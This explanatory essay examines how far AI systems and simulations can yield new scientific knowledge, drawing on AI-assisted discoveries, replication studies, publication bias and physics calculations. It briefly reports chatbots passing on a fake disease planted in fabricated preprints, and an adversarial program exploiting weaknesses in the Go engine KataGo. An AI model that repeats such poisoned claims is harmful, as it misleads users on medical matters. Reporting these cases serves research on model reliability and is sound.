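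The other four are new in different senses. One is a method of analysis, and two add evidence for existing discoveries. In one of those two, Kosmos used genetic data to argue that higher levels of the protein SOD2 in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart. Pleiotropy could undermine this argument, as it could for HDL. Mitchener and colleagues describe only one of the seven as a discovery that no human researcher had made. Kosmos found that in some neurons, the genes for flippases become less active with age. Flippases are proteins that keep a certain molecule off the outside of the cell. Immune cells treat that molecule as a signal to eat the cell, so the change might explain why these neurons die. The data recorded the activity of genes, so someone still has to check in a laboratory whether immune cells eat the neurons.

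Google's Co-Scientist provided a more famous case in February 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. They wanted to know how the same pieces had reached many different species. Their unpublished experiments showed that the shells take tails from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a virus can infect, so taking different tails gives the DNA access to new hosts. The team gave Co-Scientist a short description of the problem, and within two days it produced five hypotheses and ranked the correct one first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

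But the team had published a paper in 2023 reporting that these pieces of DNA make their own shells and take tails from viruses, and *New Scientist* reported that Co-Scientist had received it. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. Penadés told the magazine that all the parts were already published and that the system had put them together. The result is therefore a good example of Swanson's kind of discovery, and less like ten years of research compressed into two days. Penadés also needed the experiments to show that the first of the five plausible hypotheses was right, because he had little reason to trust the ranking alone.

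### Where did the enzyme finding come from?

Credit for ART, the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026, is even harder to assign. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that biologists had already identified the enzyme in the genome of a virus called MarsHill, which they published in 2021, but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene beside them. Anthropic credits Claude with noticing both.

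Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, says he had already found the system. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude. In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he adds that Claude could read parts of his group's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions, and that his group and Anthropic's found the same genes in the same viruses. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

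Mestre says he cannot prove that his work reached the model. According to Scripps News, he thinks it is more likely that Anthropic's scientists supplied more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

There is good evidence that Claude could have noticed the repeats without his drafts. In the session record, an agent reads raw DNA and remarks on the pattern. Anthropic also gave the same sequences to seven of its models. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. It often missed the repeats because it never read a stretch long enough to include more than one.

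However, a model that had learned about the system in training might focus more on that enzyme and produce much the same record, so the record does little to distinguish the two explanations. A better test would use a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything.

Anthropic also reran the whole search ten times with the same instructions, and none of the runs found the repeats. This is weak evidence that Claude didn't already know about them, since a model that did might find them more often. It also means the original success involved a good deal of luck. Ten failures in a row are unlikely if the true success rate is above about 26%, and the rate could be far lower.

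Anthropic's scientists made several of the important choices. They chose the type of enzyme, the database, and which of the reported candidates to pursue. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The most reasonable reading is that experts told Claude roughly where to look, that Claude noticed the repeats, and that the public evidence doesn't settle whether anything from Copenhagen helped.

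The follow-up also relied partly on old data. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that the first evidence of the short RNAs came from an experiment published in 2022, in which other scientists had recorded RNA while a virus infected bacteria. Mestre says his group used the same data. Anthropic's laboratory then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and detected short RNAs there too. Neither result shows that the enzyme is active or that it uses the RNAs. Mestre says in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that the systems are retrons, a known kind of bacterial system that makes DNA from an RNA template, and that they do not resemble CRISPR at all. He may be right, but other scientists cannot check his evidence until he publishes it.

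### From a proposal to a treatment

Baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, shows how much testing a literature-based proposal can need even when it is right. In early 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, looked for an approved drug that might stop the new coronavirus from entering cells. They searched a database of relationships between drugs, proteins and diseases, much of which software had extracted from papers. One promising target was AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. Of the 378 compounds in the database that inhibit AAK1, 47 were approved medicines and six inhibited it strongly. The researchers preferred baricitinib because patients could tolerate a dose high enough to affect AAK1, and because the drug also reduces inflammation by blocking proteins called Janus kinases. They published the proposal in *The Lancet* on 4 February.

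In the first large trial, with 1,033 hospital patients, adding baricitinib to the antiviral drug remdesivir cut the median time to recovery from eight days to seven. Fewer patients died, but the difference could have been due to chance. A second trial, with 1,525 patients, missed its main goal of showing that the drug keeps the disease from getting worse, but 8% of patients died on baricitinib, compared with 13% on the placebo. The largest trial, RECOVERY, reported in 2022 on 8,156 patients. Within 28 days, 12.4% of those given baricitinib had died, compared with 13.6% of those given usual care, or about one death prevented for every 80 patients treated. Doctors could not have seen an effect that small in their own patients, or calculated it from the papers available in 2020.

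The drug may also have worked mainly by reducing inflammation, the second of the two proposed reasons. Tofacitinib, another arthritis drug, blocks Janus kinases but has no detectable effect on AAK1. In a trial of 289 COVID-19 patients, 18% of those on tofacitinib died or developed respiratory failure, compared with 29% on a placebo. This suggests that reducing inflammation is enough to help, although it doesn't rule out an added benefit from blocking AAK1.

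The case for hydroxychloroquine in early 2020 was similar. It was an approved drug with known side effects, and it stopped the virus from infecting cells in a dish. In RECOVERY, 27% of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those given usual care, so the drug did not help and may have done slight harm. A careful reader might have been more doubtful from the start, because the closely related drug chloroquine had also stopped other viruses in a dish and then failed in trials against influenza and dengue. But that history could only lower the probability that hydroxychloroquine would work, and it gave no estimate of how many lives baricitinib would save.

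## How do errors and gaps in the published record limit inference?

An argument that joins several published findings, like the case for baricitinib, fails if one of the findings is false. Researchers usually report a finding as positive when it is *statistically significant*. This means that if there were no real effect, a result that strong would occur by chance less than a fixed fraction of the time, called alpha and usually set at 5%. The *power* of a study is its probability of detecting an effect that does exist. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used these two numbers to work out what share of positive findings are true:

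$$\text{share true}=\frac{\text{power}\times R}{\text{power}\times R+\alpha}$$

Here $R$ is the prior odds, the number of true hypotheses that researchers test for each false one. Suppose they test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so $R=0.1$. With a power of 0.5, they detect 50 of the true ones. With an alpha of 0.05, they also get 50 positive results from the 1,000 false hypotheses, so only half of the positive results are true.

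The share of positive findings that are true depends heavily on $R$, which nobody can observe directly. In a field where half of the tested hypotheses are true, $R$ is 1, and the same power and alpha make 91% of positive findings true. Bad practice lowers this share. If researchers in the first example turn a tenth of their negative results into positive ones, perhaps by trying several analyses and reporting the best, they end up with 55 true findings and 145 false ones.

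Errors compound when an argument depends on several findings. If three independent findings are each 70% reliable, the probability that all three hold is $0.7^3$, or about 34%. For that probability to reach 90%, each finding would need to be about 97% reliable.

### How often findings replicate

Replication projects repeat published studies and compare the results. The most recent large project, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026), covers Brazilian papers from 1998 to 2017 that used a dye test on cells, a test of gene activity or a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. Fifty-six laboratories took part, and a committee that had not seen the results accepted 90 replications of 45 experiments as valid. Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria is used. The median difference between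 treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

Some of the failures may be the replicators' fault. Almost all the replicators departed from their written plans in some way, and their measurements varied more than the original ones. But even among the 35 experiments whose replications had adequate statistical power, the success rate was only 26% to 38%. Replications of the same experiment also tended to agree better with each other than with the original, which suggests that part of the problem lies in the published results.

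*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers, carried out under SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and showed the same pattern. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success, so a single rate can mislead. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers.

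These rates do not measure the share of findings that are false. A true finding can fail to replicate because the replication was done badly or because some condition changed. SCORE's 49% is close to the one half in the example above only by coincidence. But a system that accepts each positive result in these papers as reported will often be wrong, and it will overestimate many real effects.

### What papers leave out

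An AI system could check many findings if it had the data behind them. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers that SCORE examined. SCORE's analysts precisely reproduced 77% of the results when the original researchers had shared both data and code, but only 11% when the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

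Even when the data are available, the result depends on choices about analysis that a paper may not explain. For each of 100 papers, SCORE gave the data to at least five independent analysts, who used whatever methods they thought reasonable. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their estimates closely matched the original. An AI system could run hundreds of reasonable analyses and report how much the answer varies, which would be better than publishing a single analysis.

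Laboratory conditions are harder to recover. The cancer project could not write a full protocol for any of its 193 experiments from the paper alone and had to ask the original researchers for details. In 2014 two American laboratories explained why they could not match each other's measurements of cells from human breast tissue. They had agreed on almost every step, but one stirred the tissue vigorously and the other rocked it gently, a difference neither had thought worth mentioning.

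Some of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it as a skill but have never written it down. Laboratories in the Brazilian project often could not grow cells under the published conditions, and many said they could not have foreseen such problems without prior experience with those cells or animals. A very capable reader might guess the missing step, but someone would still need to try it.

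### Why reading more papers does not remove the bias

*Publication bias* arises when researchers and journals publish positive results more readily than null results, which show no clear effect. SCORE's team found that about 90% of all 3,066 outcomes in a sample of 200 papers were significant. If studies had a power of 50%, only about half of their results would be significant even if every hypothesis were true, so either the typical study has very high power or many null results are missing.

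As an invented example, suppose the true correlation between two traits is 0.10, and many teams each study 100 people. Random error scatters their results by about 0.10, and a result has to exceed about 0.196 to be significant. If journals publish only results above this threshold, the average published result is

$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)},\qquad a=\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the true correlation, $\sigma$ the random error, $c$ the threshold, $\phi$ the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of $a$. Here $a$ is 0.96 and the average is $0.10+0.10\times1.49$, or about 0.25. Pooling 100 papers gives 0.25 with a calculated error of 0.01, and pooling 10,000 gives 0.25 with a calculated error of 0.001. The extra papers make the analyst more certain of a number two and a half times too large.

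| True correlation | Average published result, 100 people per study | Average published result, 1,000 people per study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

A careful reader can often detect this bias. If the true correlation were 0.25, about 30% of the small studies should have missed the threshold, and the reader would notice that they were missing from the journals. Large studies are also much less distorted, so a reader who gives them more weight will get close to the truth.

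If only small studies exist, the reader can try to estimate the true correlation from the published average, but true correlations of 0 and 0.10 produce published averages that differ by only about 0.015. Chance alone shifts the average of ten papers by nearly that much. Chance matters less with thousands of papers, but the reader still has to know exactly how journals chose what to publish, because a slightly different publication threshold, or a few teams that tried several analyses, could change the average by more than 0.015.

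Sometimes the missing results exist outside the journals. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which had also received the results of unpublished trials. In the published articles, 94% of the trials appeared positive, whereas the agency judged 51% of 74 trials positive. Turner's team corrected the record without recruiting new patients. An AI system with access to such files could do the same for many other drugs, but most laboratory research has no comparable archive.

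### Retracted, forged and invented findings

Journals retract papers that turn out to be seriously wrong or fraudulent, but AI systems may fail to identify them as retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three language models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted before October 2023. The models classified between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. Their output often cited the absence of any sign of retraction in the text, so they had apparently relied on the abstract rather than their training. These models ran offline. A system that looks up each paper in a retraction database could avoid most of these mistakes, but only for papers that someone has already investigated.

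*Paper mills* are businesses that sell authorship of scientific papers, many of which contain invented data. In 2023 journals retracted more than 10,000 papers, a record at the time, and most of them came from Hindawi, a publisher that paper mills had targeted. Forged papers are especially damaging when a system counts them as independent support. A real positive result from a test with a power of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.05 multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 10. A system that starts from odds of 0.1 and treats three forged positive results as real will raise the odds to 100, a probability of 99%, even though nobody has tested the hypothesis.

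AI systems repeated an invented disease, bixonimania, from fake preprints, which shows how little it can take to mislead a chatbot. According to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), researchers at Gothenburg University made up the eye condition, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot were among the chatbots that passed it on to users. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the falsehood as "painfully obvious".

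The disease's invented name made the deception easier, because no genuine research used the word, so nothing in the literature contradicted the fakes. But a real disease would normally also appear in textbooks, official classifications and patients' records, and a system that checked those could have found the name missing and flagged the papers as suspect. Forged papers about a real protein or drug would be harder to catch this way.

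### Finding errors automatically

Simple arithmetic exposes some errors. If 20 people rate their mood in whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. In 2016 Michèle Nuijten and colleagues reported using a program to recalculate published statistics and finding at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it could check. In about one in eight of the papers checked, an inconsistency may have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant.

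Fabricated data are much easier to find when the raw numbers are available. The anaesthetist John Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. He judged that data were false in 44% of the trials for which he had each patient's data, compared with 2% of those for which he had only summaries. He sometimes requested the data because he was already suspicious, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. But many of the signs he relied on, such as blocks of copied values, do not appear in a table of averages.

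Language models can now also find errors in reasoning. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe a system that divides a paper into sections, uses more computation on the harder ones and combines the resulting reports. They tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. It found 89.7% of the errors, while a single request to the same underlying model found 55.2%. The best system in an earlier study scored 21.1%, but that study graded answers more strictly, so the figures do not show how much better the new system is. In one paper, the tool constructed a counterexample to the main theorem.

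This is strong evidence that AI systems can find serious mistakes that human reviewers missed, but the test did not measure false alarms. When Google offered an earlier version to researchers submitting papers to two conferences, only 56% of survey respondents at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The problem was worse with Thelwall's three models. When he asked them to report only clear errors in the methods of ordinary published papers, all three reported errors in most of the papers. One flagged at least 97% of the papers in every journal, which is too many for its warnings to help readers decide which papers to trust.

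Proofs are unusually easy to check by reading, because a complete proof contains everything needed to judge it. An experimental paper can be internally consistent and still be wrong because of unreported contamination in a sample.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

A system that could predict which findings would fail to replicate might not need to find the exact error. In SCORE, two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the programme's three automated methods could not distinguish claims that replicate from claims that don't.

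The Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, then ran a public competition with newer methods. It graded them by the *Brier score*, which for $N$ claims is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that a claim replicates, and $o_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. None of the 10 teams in the first round did better than that. In the second round, after the organisers had released the first round's outcomes for training, all 15 teams did, on 130 claims. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that automated prediction would have to score below 0.20 consistently to be a workable way of evaluating research.

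The final round suggests that the progress was real but fragile. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, only 8 of 15 teams scored better than 0.25 on 41 claims from a separate project on health behaviour. Claims in the top fifth of the teams' ratings replicated 61% of the time, while those in the bottom fifth replicated 29% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the methods' accuracy because they use each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the outcomes were known. Ratings like these could still help someone choose which findings to test first, but they are too weak to replace the test. If three independent findings each had a 61% chance of replicating, all three would replicate only 23% of the time.

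Correcting for bias and error mostly reduces unwarranted confidence in published claims. It cannot recover an unpublished result that nobody kept or an experiment's temperature that nobody wrote down. Suppose that after these corrections, a reader thinks a finding is 50% likely to be true. A second study with a power of 0.9 and an alpha of 0.05 would raise that probability to about 95% if its result were positive and lower it to about 10% if not. Reading the original paper more carefully will rarely change the probability as much.

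The data for such a second study sometimes exist already. For 61 of the 157 papers whose effect sizes SCORE could compare, its researchers used existing data that the original study had not used. These replications succeeded about as often as those with newly collected data. An AI system could run many more of them in fields with large public surveys and government statistics. The Brazilian laboratories had no such archive, so they had to repeat the experiments by growing cells and testing rodents in the maze.

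## What can a simulation tell us that was not put into it?

When nobody has done the right experiment, an AI system may be able to run a simulation instead. But a simulation's output follows entirely from its code, its inputs and any random numbers it uses. If a programmer enters Newton's laws and the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, those laws and numbers already determine every eclipse the program will predict. It is therefore puzzling that anyone can learn something by running the program.

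### The data processing inequality

*Mutual information*, written $I$, measures how many bits one thing reveals about another on average. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $Z$ the code and inputs of a simulation, and $O$ its output. The *data processing inequality* states that

$$I(W;O)\le I(W;Z)$$

The proof is short. We can add up what $Z$ and $O$ together reveal about $W$ in either order:

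$$I(W;Z)+I(W;O\mid Z)=I(W;O)+I(W;Z\mid O)$$

The second term on the left is the information about $W$ that the output adds for someone who already has the code and inputs. It is zero because only the random numbers can still change the output, and they have nothing to do with $W$. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(W;O)$ cannot exceed $I(W;Z)$.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a sensor reports its state correctly 90% of the time. One reading gives about 0.53 bits of information about the switch's state. A program that has only this reading cannot learn more about the state, however long it runs. A second reading with an independent error raises the total to about 0.74 bits.

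The limit applies to everything that goes into the simulation, including the code. A program that includes the law of gravity builds on centuries of measurement, so we can learn far more about the planets from its output than from this week's observations alone.

### Why the output can still be new knowledge

The inequality ignores the work of extracting information. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

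$$2^{67}-1=193{,}707{,}721\times761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Mathematicians had known since 1876 that 2^67 − 1 was not prime, but nobody knew its factors until Cole found them. He reportedly said that this took him three years of Sundays. The number completely determines its factors, so only a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have learned nothing from his result.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure what a reasoner with limited computing power can learn. They consider programs $P$ that assign probabilities to some data $X$ and finish within a time limit. The best program makes the total description as short as possible:

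$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity*, the structure that the reasoner can learn, and the second is the part that still looks random. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and adding up, over the course of training, how far its error is above its final level.

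Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because there is no pattern to learn. The Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, has a lot. Its rules fit in a few lines, but running them produces "gliders" and other objects that move and collide in regular ways. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would apply the rules, but one with less does better to learn how the objects behave, and its model may end up much longer than the rules. Finzi and colleagues argue that, in this sense, computation can create information.

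This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because epiplexity measures structure in the data, whether or not the data describe anything real. A simulated universe with the wrong law of gravity can still have plenty of structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task.

A better reasoner can sometimes find a shortcut and avoid running the simulation. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that many systems have no such shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility. In 1981 he ran a family of simple rules for rows of black and white cells, expecting simple patterns, and found that one of them, rule 30, produced a pattern that looks random. He later trained a neural network on 32 million examples of such a system. It predicted the simple parts well but got the details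 of the complicated parts wrong. One small network's failure does not show that no shortcut exists, and Wolfram's general principle has not been proven. But if he is right, even a very capable AI system would have to run many simulations step by step.

### Chess and Go

The rules of chess and Go define the games completely, so a simulated game is a real game and the simulator cannot be wrong about it. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned both games by playing against itself (*self-play*), with no human examples. Its neural network evaluated a position by suggesting moves and estimating who would win. A search then used the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. After each game, training adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and the actual result. In 2018 DeepMind reported that after nine hours of training, AlphaZero won 155 games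 and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

Calculation can also overturn what experts believe about a game. Chess players had long thought that a king and knight could reach a safe defensive position against a king and two bishops. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson worked backwards from every possible checkmate and found that the bishops usually win, though a win can take 66 moves. His calculation covered every position with these pieces, so nobody needed to test the conclusion in tournaments.

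Self-play does not cover every position, so its conclusions are less certain. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly by self-play and was far stronger than any human. Their best attack won more than 97% of its games, and human players could learn to copy it. KataGo had apparently trained on too few of the unusual positions the attack produces. However, Wang's team found the weakness by playing more games, without measuring anything new in the outside world.

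King argues that science suits AI partly because it is abstract, like chess and Go. The comparison works well for deriving the consequences of established laws, but less well for the rest of science, because a chess program starts with complete and correct rules, whereas scientists are often trying to find the rules.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics needs no measurements either. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Each result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims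 to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports such proofs for about 42% of the main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports them for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. The two figures probably measure different things, but by either one, most of the results had no machine-checked proof.

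OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

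Even with a Lean proof, people have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The computer confirms only that the statement follows from the axioms. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that $2-3=0$. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

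The written argument can also differ from the one in Lean. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the paper with its Lean code and finds that at least one estimate in the paper is stronger than the one proved in the code. The Lean check therefore does not guarantee the written proof. The result probably still holds. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the code contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's.

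More computation can do much of the remaining checking. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, into Lean. Axiom says that while doing so it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Such checking can make the conclusion of a doubtful proof reliable without any laboratory work.

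A proof about equations cannot replace a measurement of the world. According to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, some smooth flows develop infinite values in a finite time. But the equations treat a fluid as continuous, and water consists of molecules, so even a correct proof does not show that any real water would do this. It shows only that the equations eventually fail to describe such a flow.

### Hydrogen sulfide

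For compressed hydrogen sulfide, calculation did predict something about real matter. In 1968 the physicist Neil Ashcroft argued that hydrogen under enough pressure would become a metal that superconducts at high temperatures. In an ordinary superconductor, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs that carry current without resistance. Light atoms such as hydrogen vibrate quickly, which helps superconductivity persist at higher temperatures. In 2004 Ashcroft suggested that hydrogen-rich compounds might need less pressure than pure hydrogen.

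In 2014, Yinwei Li, Yanming Ma and colleagues in China calculated that hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, would superconduct below about 80 kelvin (−193 °C) at 160 gigapascals, roughly 1.6 million times atmospheric pressure. The same year, another group in China, Defang Duan, Tian Cui and colleagues, predicted that H₃S, which has more hydrogen, would start to superconduct at 191 to 204 kelvin when cooled at 200 gigapascals.

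Duan's team searched by computer for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy, then calculated how the atoms vibrate and how strongly the vibrations affect the electrons. A standard formula gives the temperature at which superconductivity begins:

$$T_c=\frac{\omega}{1.2}\exp\left(-\frac{1.04(1+\lambda)}{\lambda-\mu^*(1+0.62\lambda)}\right)$$

Here $\omega$ is an average vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, $\lambda$ is the strength of the attraction that the vibrations cause, and $\mu^*$ represents the repulsion between electrons. The calculation gave $\omega$ as about 1,335 kelvin and $\lambda$ as 2.19. The team did not calculate $\mu^*$ but used the customary range of 0.10 to 0.13, which gives 204 to 191 kelvin.

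In 2015 Alexander Drozdov, Mikhail Eremets and colleagues reported superconductivity in compressed hydrogen sulfide at 203 kelvin, then a record. Li's prediction of 80 kelvin had prompted their experiment. Duan's much more accurate prediction appeared in November 2014, but the experiment was probably already well under way by then, because Drozdov's team first announced superconductivity, at 190 kelvin, about three weeks later.

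The two predictions differed because they were about different substances. Drozdov's team loaded H₂S into their pressure cell, but under pressure it apparently broke down:

$$3\,\text{H}_2\text{S}\rightarrow2\,\text{H}_3\text{S}+\text{S}$$

Later X-ray measurements supported this explanation. Li's team had found that H₂S would not separate into pure hydrogen and pure sulfur, but they had not considered this reaction. Their figure may have been about right for H₂S itself.

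This is a strong success for simulation, because nobody had fitted the calculation to measurements of superconducting H₃S. But Duan's figure was still a hypothesis in November 2014. The measurement settled whether H₃S would form and whether the approximations used in such calculations had shifted the figure by tens of degrees.

### Inference or experiment?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of activity simulation is. In 2012 Claus Beisbart and John Norton argued that simulations are inferences, which derive conclusions from assumptions. They included Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers and can look like experiments with dice. For example, we can estimate $\pi$ by scattering random points over a square and finding the share that fall inside a quarter circle. With a million points, the estimate is usually within about 0.002 of the true value. The method works because of geometry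 and the laws of probability, and we learn nothing new from it about the device that produced the random numbers.

Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that a simulation study is also an experiment, because someone sets the state of a physical machine, the computer, and observes what it does. She also denied that an experiment on the same material as the system being studied is always better than a simulation. A good weather model may be a better guide to tomorrow's rain than a tank of real air and water. Her view is compatible with much of Beisbart and Norton's. Someone who runs a weather model observes a computer, but any conclusion about the weather depends on whether the program represents the atmosphere well enough.

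Mary Morgan, who has also described simulations as a kind of experiment, proposed in 2005 that a model can surprise the people who built it, whereas an experiment can also confound them by producing something their theory cannot explain. In 1955 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam published a simulation, programmed by Mary Tsingou, of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They expected the energy to spread among all the possible modes of vibration, but almost all of it returned to the mode where it had started. The result surprised them, but it followed from the equations they had put in.

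Sherrilyn Roush argued in 2018 that, other things being equal, experiments are better than simulations for some questions. If the answer depends on a feature of the world that the investigator does not know about, a real sample already has that feature, but a simulation has it only if someone happens to include it. Drozdov's team did not need to predict that H₂S would turn into H₃S, because this happened in their sample anyway. Roush accepts that other things are often not equal. Nobody can experiment on the inside of a star, and we may learn less about patients from an experiment on the wrong animal than from a good simulation.

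Her argument is strongest where a simulation's rules exclude the effect. A simulation of the Solar System that uses only Newton's law will never produce the extra 43 arcseconds per century of precession in Mercury's orbit, however precisely it runs. It can help reveal the discrepancy, but only when someone compares its results with observations.

Approximations can exclude effects too. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in a copper oxide, and related materials superconduct above 130 kelvin at normal pressure. Most physicists think atomic vibrations alone cannot explain this. The Schrödinger equation presumably allows the effect, but the formula that worked for H₃S includes only the attraction caused by vibrations. A program that relied on that formula could have missed the best copper oxide superconductors even if it had searched every copper oxide.

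## How accurate are simulations when the governing laws are known?

Physicists already know the law behind ordinary chemistry and materials. In principle, the Schrödinger equation determines how atoms bond, how fast reactions run and which materials conduct electricity. For electrons in a steady state it reads

$$\hat H\Psi=E\Psi$$

Here $\Psi$ is the *wavefunction*, which describes all the electrons together, and $E$ is their energy. The symbol $\hat H$ stands for the electrons' motion, their attraction to the atomic nuclei and their repulsion from one another.

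The repulsion makes the equation very hard to solve. Each electron's behaviour depends on where all the others are, so the wavefunction has a value for every combination of positions. If a program divides space into $K$ points along each of three dimensions, $N$ electrons require $K^{3N}$ numbers. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Even a coarse grid with $K=10$ requires $10^{84}$ numbers. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers repeat, but more than $10^{54}$ different ones remain. Rutile, the common form of titanium dioxide, has 76 electrons in its repeating unit, which raises the full count, including repeats, to $10^{228}$.

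### Approximating the electrons

*Density functional theory* (DFT), the most widely used approximation, replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, which is a single number at each point in space. On the same coarse grid, that is 1,000 numbers. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the lowest-energy state is enough, in principle, to determine its energy exactly. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham split the energy into four parts:

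$$E[\rho]=T_s[\rho]+V[\rho]+J[\rho]+E_{xc}[\rho]$$

$T_s$ is the energy of motion of imaginary electrons that have the same density $\rho$ but do not repel one another. $V$ is the energy of attraction to the nuclei, and $J$ is the energy of ordinary electrical repulsion among the electrons. A computer can calculate all three. The *exchange-correlation* term $E_{xc}$ covers everything else, mainly how electrons avoid each other, and nobody knows a usable exact formula for it.

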